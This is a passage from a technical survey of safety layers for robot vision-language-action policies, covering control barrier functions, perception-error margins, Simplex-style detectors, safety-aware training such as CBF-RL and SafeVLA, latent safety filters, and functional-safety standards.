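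*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the policy itself to tell obstacles from targets. When a VLA computes an action, its attention heads assign weights to different parts of the image, and one head in π0.5 puts most of its weight on the object that the arm is about to reach for. At every step, the filter reads this head's weights and treats every object as an obstacle except the one with the most weight. If no object clearly has the most, it treats them all as obstacles. An image-segmentation network tracks every object as it moves. The complete filter, called KNOWS, takes 49 milliseconds a step, just under the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps a second.

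Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves between two points in 1.5 seconds. Collisions occurred in an average of 70.8% of these episodes under a filter that was given the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it, and in 26.9% under KNOWS, which tracks the obstacle. But tracking can introduce errors. In the Long suite with a stationary obstacle across the path, collisions occurred in 39.5% of episodes under KNOWS, compared with 14.0% under the filter that never updated.

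The argument for verifying the layer alone assumes that the policy affects the layer only through its commands, so reading the policy's attention also weakens that argument. If the policy mistakes a vase for its target, KNOWS exempts the vase. After retraining the policy, a laboratory would have to check that the same attention head still marks the target.

### Why the policy fails after the filter steps in

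Stronger filters have mostly increased the share of episodes that end with no collision but an unfinished task, shown in the last column of the table. That share was about a fifth with AEGIS and nearly two-fifths with VLPSA and WBAG. Some of these robots got stuck in front of an obstacle, as in the earlier examples. Others failed because the filter had moved the robot into situations the policy had not encountered in training.

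Most VLAs learn from human demonstrations which action should follow each camera image. Suppose that in every demonstration the gripper travelled to the bowl about 15 centimetres above the table. The network has learned sensible actions from thousands of images taken at that height. Now a carton stands in the way, and the filter lifts the gripper to 40 centimetres to get past it. The wrist camera shows the table from a height that appears nowhere in the training data, so the network may output a poor action, which leads to an even less familiar view and a worse action after that. The filter still keeps the arm from hitting anything, but it cannot bring the arm back to the task.

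Action chunks add to the problem. Suppose the policy has output ten actions that each move the gripper one centimetre forward, followed by one that closes the fingers. If the filter raises the gripper by three centimetres during the third action, the remaining forward actions don't lower it, and the fingers close above the bowl. The policy cannot correct this until its next pass, and then only if it recognises what it sees.

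*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering actions one at a time suits VLAs poorly. Its filter corrects the whole chunk of actions in one calculation, and on a real robot the arm went around a bottle and completed its task. Wilkinson and colleagues object that a filter working only on chunks responds too slowly when something enters the workspace. VLPSA treats the chunk as a path for the gripper to follow and filters the joint velocities many times along the way. Its program also includes a soft requirement to return to the path, which is dropped whenever it conflicts with safety.

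*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem as a gap between two probability distributions: p₀, over the states in the demonstrations, and p_S, over the states the robot visits when the filter is running. Imitation makes the policy competent on p₀, but success at the task depends on how it performs on p_S. The gap is small when the filter seldom acts, and it grows as the filter acts more often or makes larger corrections. It is likely to be largest with a strict filter in a crowded scene. This fits the pattern in the table, although none of those studies measured the gap directly.

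### Braking without leaving the path

A filter can avoid most of this gap if it changes only the robot's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) applies this approach to diffusion policies, which produce actions by refining random numbers in steps. Its filter, PACS, converts the policy's action chunk into a smooth path with a speed at each point. Then, up to 1,000 times a second, it calculates everywhere a nearby person or object could reach, given their maximum speed and acceleration and the measurement error. If the robot can continue for one more step and still stop on its path before it could hit anything, it continues. Otherwise it carries out the stopping motion that the filter checked in the previous step. The proof works the same way as for black-box Simplex.

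Slowing the robot helps only if the policy still receives inputs like those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues give the policy camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so an arm that has paused halfway produces much the same input as an arm passing through that point.

In one experiment, a real Franka arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person reached in to take the green ones. The robot completed the task in 80% of runs with PACS and in 43% with a barrier-function filter. Plots of the gripper's path showed the barrier filter repeatedly pushing the arm out of the region the demonstrations covered. Without any filter, the policy succeeded in 77% of runs, but every one of them broke the safety limits at some point.

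The gap was far larger in simulation, where a ball moved around the table during three standard tasks. Average success was 4% with the barrier filter and 69% with PACS under the same ban on contact. With the PACS braking switched off, success was 70%, so the braking barely reduced success.

That 4% seems to conflict with the results on SafeLIBERO, where barrier filters raised task success. The difference is probably due mainly to the obstacles. In SafeLIBERO they stand still, so the arm has to get past each one only once, and the unfiltered policy fails many tasks because it knocks obstacles over. A ball that keeps moving can push the arm away repeatedly. Römer and colleagues also ran the barrier filter as a baseline for their own method, and a team that specialised in barrier functions might have got better results with it.

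PACS has the opposite weakness. If a carton stands on the path, the robot brakes in front of it and stays there, because the filter does not plan a path around it. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. A robot in a kitchen will meet both people and cartons, and braking is suitable only when the obstacle will soon move, as a person's hand will.

Huang and colleagues allow the detour and prepare the policy for it. They keep a barrier filter like the one in AEGIS, but collect demonstrations without obstacles in which the arm reaches its goal by varied routes, some curved and some shifted left or right. They prove that if the new demonstrations are closer to p_S than the old ones, any mixture of the two is also closer than the old ones alone. The proof treats p_S as fixed, though in practice retraining the policy changes where the robot goes. In tests on a real Franka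 arm, their policies succeeded without collisions in up to 90% of trials, compared with 0% for policies trained in the usual way. For both VLAs they tried, varied demonstrations also worked better than the same number of ordinary ones, which is good evidence that unfamiliar states cause many of the failures.

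## What if the layer misjudges the scene?

A barrier function protects only against the obstacles it represents. If a wine glass is missing from the map, the arm can knock it over while h stays positive and every command satisfies the quadratic program. The safety proof is still valid, but it assumes accurate sensing, so its guarantee doesn't apply in this case.

Many safety layers therefore still depend on machine learning, even though they are separable from the policy. AEGIS relied on neural networks to find its one obstacle, and their errors caused some of its collisions. A layer can rely less on learning if it only has to detect that something occupies a point in space, which a laser scanner and some geometry can do. Identifying that object as a laptop, a hand or the bowl the robot should pick up nearly always takes a neural network.

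### Subtracting the error

Suppose a sensor's distance readings are wrong by at most ε. The simplest remedy is to subtract ε from h before enforcing the barrier condition. For the robot approaching a stationary person, with a minimum gap of 0.1 metres and α at 2 per second, the speed limit becomes

u ≤ 2(d_measured − ε − 0.1)

The measured distance minus ε is never more than the true distance, so this limit is at least as strict as one based on the true distance, and the earlier proof applies to the true distance. If ε is 3 centimetres, the robot stops between 10 and 16 centimetres from the person, depending on the error. Without the margin, it could stop only 7 centimetres away.

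Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that overestimating the distance to an obstacle is dangerous, while underestimating it only makes a vehicle drive worse. The safety argument therefore needs a strict bound only on overestimates. In their tests on road data, they allowed an overestimate of 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance. For an object one metre from a robot arm, that would be 15 centimetres, which is far too much on a crowded table.

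The margin also covers only objects that the sensor has found. If a network misses the wine glass, the reported distance is the distance to the wall behind it, and that error is larger than any reasonable ε.

### Errors in direction

A position error can also change the direction of the gradient of h. If the robot is near the earlier disc of radius 0.5 metres, but 5 centimetres lower than its measured position of (−0.6, 0), the filter calculates that moving straight up at 0.5 metres a second keeps its distance from the disc unchanged. The robot actually approaches the disc at about 4 centimetres a second, and would approach twice as fast if it moved at twice the speed.

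Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin that grows with the size of the command:

∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −α(h)

The filter evaluates every term here at the measured state. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the maximum changes in ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g per unit of error in the state. For the disc, L₁ is zero because the robot accepts velocity commands. L₂ equals α, which reproduces the simple margin. L₃ is 2 per metre because the direction away from the disc turns fastest at its edge, half a metre from the centre. With ε at 2 centimetres, the filter that returned (0.2, 0.3) now returns about (0.15, 0.29), so it also slightly reduces the sideways motion.

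The condition is harder to satisfy around small objects. For a bottle of radius 5 centimetres, L₃ is 20 per metre. If the error can also reach 5 centimetres, no command counts as increasing the distance under the condition, because a robot beside the bottle might be on either side of it.

The guarantee requires a known worst-case error and measurements that each correspond to only one state. A cupboard door that hides a hand breaks the second requirement, because the camera image is the same whether or not the hand is there. Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the idea with a backup policy and tried it on a real Segway with a stereo camera. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a robust filter without needing to know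 the size of the error, but tested it only in simulation.

### When the error has no upper limit

Worst-case margins make robots cautious, and learning the error from data can remove the formal guarantee. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) offers a compromise by bounding the probability that the robot leaves the safe set, which works even for disturbances with no maximum size.

In the simplest version, the filter chooses commands so that the next value of h is, on average, at least γ times the present one, with γ slightly below 1. If h starts at h₀ and can never exceed M, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

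1 − γᴷh₀/M

With γ at 0.9999 and h starting at its maximum, the bound is about 10% for 1,000 steps, or 25 seconds at 40 steps a second. After an hour it is practically 100%, which is too loose to be useful. Sharper bounds require a limit on how far h can jump in one step.

All such bounds rest on an assumption about how the errors are distributed, which is hard to verify for a network in a new kitchen. Even an error margin that fails on one image in a million will fail about every seven hours at 40 images a second. The failures also tend to come in runs, because a network that fails to detect a clear plastic bottle in one image will probably miss it in the next.

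### The age of the map

A perfectly accurate map still goes out of date. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 4 centimetres between updates at 40 a second, and 8 centimetres at 20 a second. Just before a new map arrives, the age of the one in use is one update period plus the time it took to compute. VLPSA updated its map 40 times a second and needed 8.5 milliseconds for the calculation in one test, so the hand could move about 5.4 centimetres in that time. KNOWS runs at 20 steps a second and takes 49 milliseconds to compute, so the hand could move about 16 centimetres. Neither distance includes movement during the camera's delay.

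If the layer has no information about which way the hand will move, it has to enlarge the hand by this distance in every direction, on top of the sensor error. This quickly becomes impractical in clutter. To pass between two objects, a gripper 10 centimetres wide needs a gap of 18 centimetres with a 4-centimetre margin, 26 with an 8-centimetre margin and 42 with a 16-centimetre margin, and few kitchen shelves have gaps that wide.

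Designers could apply the margin only to things that might move, but then the layer has to tell a hand from a jar, which again requires the neural network. They can also measure the hand's velocity and predict its position, so the margin only has to cover changes in velocity and errors in measuring it. If the hand accelerates at no more than 10 metres per second squared, it can stray about 5 centimetres from its predicted position in a tenth of a second, instead of 16.

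### A simple detector that checks a learned one

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. Bansal, Kim and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with published investigations. In three, the system had not detected a truck or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

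The main argument is that a car can avoid an obstacle without classifying it, because it must stay out of the same space whether the obstacle is a truck or a wall. The safety layer can therefore use a much simpler detector than the rest of the car does.

The detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances along a vertical stack of beams. It computes the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. The slope is near zero on flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a truck. The algorithm treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. Because the method relies only on geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. For the lidar in a public dataset from Waymo, the minimum height was under half a metre throughout the sensor's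 75-metre range.

While the car drives, the safety layer compares its obstacles with those from the learned detector. If the learned detector has missed one that the car might hit before it could stop, the layer brakes. The car also has to stay below a speed at which it can stop within the distance D at which detection is certain. With a delay of L seconds and braking at a, the car covers vL + v²/(2a) before it stops, so the limit is

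v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulated car, this limit was 17.7 metres a second, or about 64 kilometres an hour, with L at 10 milliseconds. Raising L to 48 milliseconds, the sum of the slowest measured times for the detector and the fault check, lowers the limit only to about 17.4 metres a second. The change is small because the car has about 21 metres in which to stop, far more than a robot arm has next to a hand.

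Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the detector to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic check matched 7,402 of these and flagged 163 possible misses. The team inspected those by hand and attributed 153 to labels larger than the real object and 10 to a single vehicle that the detector had split in two. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles. This is encouraging, but the team judged its own doubtful cases, and many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicles in successive scans, so there were far fewer independent tests.

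They also ran about 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. When they deleted the stationary vehicle from the learned detector's output, the car did exactly as well as one that braked fully from the start, provided it was below the speed limit. Above the limit, it crashed more often.

The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group the points and remove noise. It also assumes that each beam reflects off the first solid thing it hits. Fog and very dark or transparent surfaces violate that assumption, so a robot arm with a similar detector could still miss the wine glass. The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

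### Which learned outputs the layer may use

Perception Simplex brakes too often because it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. Designers normally forbid this because it lets an unverified network influence the verified part.

The paper permits the safety layer to borrow an output when that output and the monitored one do not depend on each other. Lane detection qualifies because the obstacle detector doesn't use its results. A preprocessing network that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could make the detector miss a truck and also keep the safety layer from catching the mistake. By this rule, KNOWS should not take its list of obstacles from the policy's attention.

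If only the obstacle detector fails, Synergistic Simplex keeps the safety guarantee of the earlier design, Perception Simplex. If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, and Synergistic Simplex is riskier. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time unless the safety layer catches it, and a lane fault disables Synergistic Simplex's safety layer half the time. When both faults occur, the chance of a crash is 10% with Perception Simplex, about 50% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no safety layer.

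This makes shared causes of error important. In the test system, one end-to-end driving model detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same cameras and lidar. The two outputs count as independent because neither is computed from the other, but low sun shining into a camera could still make both wrong.

Bansal and colleagues ran each design ten times in the CARLA simulator. They replayed commands from an empty road so that the learned system would ignore the obstacle.

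| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in the lane, both safety layers stopped the car, and it never finished its route. Synergistic Simplex can also send the learned planner the missed obstacle's location so the car can change lanes. The driving model in CARLA couldn't accept it, so the team tested this in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 routes. No single car has yet used both links, and all the experiments assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lanes.

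### Hazards that are not shapes

A cup of hot coffee held over a laptop touches nothing, so a barrier built from distances permits it. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turn common-sense rules against such actions into constraints. Their software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 images, and neural networks divide it into labelled objects. The software then queries GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about each object. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that the cup must not go above the laptop, and that the robot should take extra care near the laptop and should not freely rotate the cup.

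To enforce the rule about "above", the software copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets. The barrier function is zero on the surface of this shape, so the space over the laptop becomes an obstacle even though it is empty. To make the robot more careful, the software uses a smaller α. In one demonstration, the team replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4, so the gripper could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast.

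| Rule or judgement | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The gripper stays out of the space above the laptop | A barrier condition |
| The gripper approaches that space slowly | A barrier condition with a smaller α |
| The cup stays upright | A penalty in the quadratic program |
| The object is a laptop | Neural networks that label images |
| Water above a laptop is dangerous | GPT-4o's answer |

Only the barrier conditions are guaranteed to hold, and that guarantee assumes a static scene and known shapes for the robot and the object it holds. The program can trade the penalty on tilting against following the command. The penalty reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75% in the experiments, but the proof does not guarantee that the cup won't spill.

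The team tested GPT-4o on a set of more than 50 constraints. When asked about one object and relation at a time, it found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. When asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. Most of its errors were unnecessary constraints, which restrict the robot but are safer than missing ones, which expose people to a hazard. However, the team adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on their validation set, so the results may be worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

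On a real arm, people steered the robot through 40 trajectories with each type of filter. With a cup of water in a scene with books, the robot violated a constraint 70% of the time without a filter and 65% with a filter for collisions only. With the semantic filter, it violated none in this or any other scene. These results show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but they don't show that GPT-4o chose the right ones. The filter also didn't slow down people collecting demonstrations in a small study, who completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without.

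Keeping a knife from pointing at a person is harder, because the constraint depends on an angle and the person moves. Designers could write h = cos 30° − k·r, where k and r are unit vectors, k along the blade and r from the knife to the person. Keeping h at or above zero keeps the blade pointed at least 30 degrees away from the person. But if somebody one metre away walks sideways at 1.6 metres a second, the wrist may have to turn at about 92 degrees a second. Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work.

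### When the robot is supposed to touch something

A filter has to exempt the object the robot should grasp. If a network wrongly marks a hand as that object, the filter stops protecting the hand.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into a route through free space and a contact phase at its end. The route can bend around an obstacle, but the contact phase must happen at the target, even if a carton stands beside it. A filter that corrects one command at a time can keep the gripper off the carton but cannot switch the grasp to the other side. A language model writes the robot's program and draws a route, and separate software rejects any route that crosses the obstacle's bounding box. For the grasp, the system chooses the direction farthest from a neighbouring obstacle. If no direction is clear, it turns the gripper and lowers the object vertically.

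With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the system finished 81.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes and avoided collisions in 91.9%. Without the two additions, the same agent avoided collisions in only 34.4%, although it had been instructed not to touch the obstacle. Xu and colleagues do not prove that the system is safe, and they note that the route check relies on an approximate measurement of the scene.

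During contact, designers can replace the limit on distance with a limit on speed or force. If a gripper with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hits a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and the motors add no push, the peak force is about 22 newtons at 0.1 metres a second and 112 at 0.5. A speed limit that applies whenever the filter has exempted an object therefore reduces the harm from a wrong exemption, although a knife pushed slowly into a hand can still injure it. The limit works even if no network recognises the object.

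## Can training replace the layer?

Some researchers would rather train the policy to behave safely and run the robot without a filter, and they have good reasons. Filters can be overly cautious and take time to compute, and their corrections can push the arm into positions its policy wasn't trained on. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds that a humanoid has little computing power to spare and only a noisy estimate of its own state, which any filter would have to rely on.

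A policy can also become dependent on its filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may perform badly without it, and the earlier disc example shows why. The filter changed a command of (0.5, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.3), and would have changed (5, 0.3) to the same command. If the reward depends only on what the robot does, both original commands earn the same reward, so training does not teach the policy to slow down.

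### Training with a filter, running without one

Yang and colleagues use the filter only in simulation. It corrects each command before the simulated robot carries it out, and the reward includes a penalty for having needed the correction:

r = min(0, ∇h·u_nom + αh) + e^(−|u_nom − u|²/σ²) − 1

Here u_nom is the policy's command and u is the filtered one. The first term is minus the shortfall in the barrier condition. The remaining part is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. With σ at 0.5, both parts are about −0.3 for the command (0.5, 0.3), and they are −4.8 and −1 for (5, 0.3). The policy now gets a higher reward if it slows down before the filter forces it to.

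The team tested the two ingredients separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

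Without its filter, the policy in the second row did worse than one trained with no safety measures, which is a direct measure of its dependence on the filter. The pendulum networks of Phan, Grosu and colleagues behaved in much the same way when trained only on the layer's replacement commands.

Most of what the policy learned came from the penalty. When tested with the filter off, policies trained with both the filter and the penalty scored only 0.8 percentage points higher than those trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%) when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion, so filtering during training probably does help in that case. It also prevented collisions while the policy was learning.

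But removing the filter from the best policy raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. This was an easy case, since the point robot can change its velocity instantly.

The hardware tests used a Unitree G1 with no runtime filter. A depth camera located obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them when an operator's commands would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its foot and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier, but got up and down with the barrier-trained policy. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so these demonstrations provide little evidence of reliability.

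The stair-climbing example is still a good argument for training. The barrier function was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, which the simulator provides exactly. The real robot could not see the stairs and climbed them using its joint and body sensors. A runtime filter could not have used that barrier without extra sensing.

Yang and colleagues prove that a filter designed for continuous time still works in a simulator that advances in small steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. The proof assumes the filter is running, so it doesn't cover the G1 once the filter is removed, even in situations like those in training.

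### Keeping the filter and training around it

A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters only if the filter fails or someone removes it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies the filter rarely has to override. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter, and leaves safety out of the task reward. In both systems, the filter that decides which actions are safe is itself a trained network.

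*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind an idealised safety filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, so filtering does not necessarily limit what a policy can learn. Practical filters are not ideal and may still reduce performance. Still, the result suggests that much of the conflict between filter and policy comes from adding the filter after training.

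A differentiable barrier layer, such as BarrierNet, makes the quadratic program the last stage of the network, both during training and afterwards. Because the layer is differentiable, training can calculate how each weight affects the corrected command and tune α at the same time. If the program stays in place at run time, every command that leaves the network satisfies the barrier condition, under the usual assumptions about the model and sensors. The designer has to cap α, because training could otherwise produce a value too large for the brakes or the control rate. The policy can also still come to depend on the filter. While the filter is acting, a small change in the commanded speed towards the obstacle has no effect on the output, so the policy needs a separate penalty to learn to slow down.

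Some constraints have no formula to differentiate. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) proposes a differentiable safeguard that needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether an action is feasible.

### Giving a VLA a budget of violations

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy itself and uses no filter at any stage. Its simulated robot finds and picks up objects in procedurally generated homes. Software counts violations, such as knocking over fragile items, touching a lit stove or hitting something that has just left the camera's view. Training maximises task reward subject to a limit b on the average number of violations per episode.

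A number λ sets the price of a violation. After each round, training updates it by

λ ← λ + η(average cost − b)

where η is a step size. If the robot exceeds its budget, violations become more expensive, and if it stays within budget they become cheaper. The team set b at 20% of the cost that a rival method, FLaRe, reached when it fine-tuned the policy for task success alone.

| Task | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
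|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick it up | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find it and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

This is a large improvement, and it did not reduce task success. Subtracting the violations from the reward instead worked less well and cut success on the combined task to 45%. Training in single rooms without the deliberately placed hazards raised the safety cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0.

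Some of SafeVLA's caution carried over to new situations. In tasks designed to be impossible, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, whose robot kept colliding with things. SafeVLA also had far lower costs on five kinds of misbehaviour that training had not explicitly penalised, such as getting stuck in doorways.

But training limits only the average number of violations over the training scenes, so it guarantees nothing about a single episode, in or out of training. A budget of two violations per episode allows two in every episode, or 200 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. On the combined task the robot still committed about eight violations per episode. Zhang and colleagues report that training eliminated episodes with a cost above 10. Yet changing the colours in the scene raised the average cost of the combined task to 15.3, so some episodes must have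 gone over 10. The team also ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot, but showed the result only on video.

Hu and colleagues, defending AEGIS, also object that a policy trained this way has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to improve the training by learning a reachability value from camera images, then rewarding task progress where that value indicates safety and recovery where it doesn't. It reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average across five benchmarks, which leaves 43% that the training doesn't remove.

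### Barriers inside action generation

π0.5 and similar VLAs produce actions by flow matching. The network starts from random numbers and adjusts them in about ten steps until they form a chunk of actions. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply a barrier function during those steps, without retraining the policy.

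After each step, their software adds up the ten movements in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's path. It then requires

B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_(j−1)

at every point j on the path, where B is the clearance from the obstacle minus a 1-centimetre margin. With γ at 0.9, the clearance above the margin may shrink by at most 90% from one point to the next. If the path fails the test, a solver finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that passes, and the network continues from the corrected version. The policy can therefore adapt the rest of its plan to the detour, and the detour can begin well before the gripper reaches the obstacle.

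On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes, against 77.9% for AEGIS and 18.7% for the policy alone. (AEGIS did somewhat better here than in the four studies compared earlier.) The method's lead over AEGIS was larger in task success, at 81.6% against 68.1%. That lead grew to 76.8% against 43.8% in the Long suite, which supports the idea that late corrections to finished actions disrupt the policy. Episodes took about 14% more steps.

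The remaining collisions occurred even though the simulator supplied the obstacles' exact positions. The barriers cover only the gripper, and the distance formula measures along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, which can overstate the gap. For an obstacle centred 10 centimetres to the side of the gripper and 12 centimetres along its longer axis, the formula overstates the gap by about 0.85 centimetres, which is most of the safety margin.

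The solver runs once more after the network's last step, so if it finds a solution, the finished chunk meets the barrier conditions whatever the network produced, even in scenes unlike the training data. In this respect the method resembles a runtime filter and differs from SafeVLA. However, the problem is nonlinear and the solver may fail, and the published algorithm has no fallback. Nothing checks the chunk again while the robot carries it out. The method is also harder to separate from the policy than a filter beneath it, because it needs access to the intermediate steps and works only with policies that generate actions this way.

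Softer guidance lacks even that final check. In *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026), a policy's success rate fell from 99.8% to about 21% when a new obstacle stood in the way. Ordinary guidance that penalised predicted collisions raised the rate to 36%, and a modified form raised it to as much as 81%.

### Learning what counts as unsafe

There is no known formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter that learns the unsafe set from camera images instead. The filter uses a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how an action will change it.

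The team recorded a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles 1,300 times. In 1,000 recordings the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled the contents. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a small network learned to recognise those states. During training, the team then ran the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation described earlier, using the world model's predictions instead of equations of motion.

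The resulting value V becomes negative once a spill is unavoidable, which may be well before one is visible. The calculation also produces a backup policy. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and switches to the backup if V would fall below a threshold.

To test the filter, the team deliberately trained a bad policy, which lifted the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs lost only one sweet each. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm by hand.

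This filter is still a separable safety layer, but Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the spill detector and the value function can all be wrong. It still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and so move differently.

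Later work explains such failures. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model can predict a harmless outcome for a situation unlike its training data, and the filter then lets the action through. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same latent state. The filter must then treat them alike, so it either blocks a harmless action or accepts a dangerous one.

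*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with the camera images that follow. When the predictions have been poor, the filter evaluates the action over a wider range of possible states and uses the worst case. This should help with a bag that behaves oddly from the first touch, but it cannot help if the spill is the first sign of error.

### Training, filter or both

Two of these studies show what a runtime filter adds to a policy that has already had safety training. In CBF-RL, the filter cut failures from 7.3% to 1.0%. Nakamura and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation, where an arm had to pull a block from between two others without toppling them. The policy had been penalised for toppling blocks during training, but it still toppled them in 18 of 50 runs. With the latent filter, that fell to 10, and the number of runs in which it completed the task safely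 rose from 32 to 40. The samples are small and the tasks simple, but training did not make the filter redundant in either case.

Safety training is valuable even on a robot that will always have a filter, because it should reduce the number of corrections and it limits the damage if the filter fails. In the CBF-RL test, with the filter switched off, the policy trained with the penalty failed in 7% of runs and the one trained without it failed in 61%. The benefit shrinks if the policy and the filter depend on the same camera and neither detects the obstacle.

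Training does not, however, guarantee that a property holds for every output of the policy, so a company that removed the layer would again need the very long tests described earlier. The case for removing it is strongest when no available sensor can measure a constraint at run time, as with the riser the G1 could not detect. Even then, the company could keep a simpler layer for other hazards, such as people nearby.

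No VLA study described here compares ordinary and safety-trained policies, each with and without a filter. The SafeLIBERO experiments mostly add filters to ordinary policies, while SafeVLA trains without a filter and counts violations differently, so their results cannot be combined. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a barrier-function method as one of the baselines for its own safety training, so it compares the two as alternatives.

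An adequate study would run all four combinations with the same VLA, scenes and definition of a collision. It would record task success, the severity of each collision, and how often and how strongly the filter intervened. Some scenes should differ from training in ways that matter physically, as the stiffer bags did, and the filter should fail partway through some runs. The study would need about 2,300 episodes for each combination to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% collision rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical in simulation but a great deal of work on a real arm.

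## What do safety standards and laws require?

Standards for industrial machines mostly set requirements for safety functions, such as a stop that triggers when somebody opens a gate, and set few for the software that chooses the movements. In principle, a manufacturer can therefore run a learned policy on an industrial robot without proving anything about it, provided that guards and safety-rated functions control every hazard the policy could create.

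### A function, a result and a reliability

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Engineers list the hazards, and if they can't design a hazard out or fence it off, they define a safety function with a name, an intended result and a required reliability. The intended result of a robot's protective stop, for example, is that hazardous movement stops when a device such as a light curtain detects somebody.

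ISO 13849 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), while IEC 61508 and its machinery version, IEC 62061, use safety integrity levels (SIL). Both scales are based on dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act. For example, a relay fails dangerously if its contacts weld shut and it can no longer cut the power, but it fails safely if it cuts the power for no reason.

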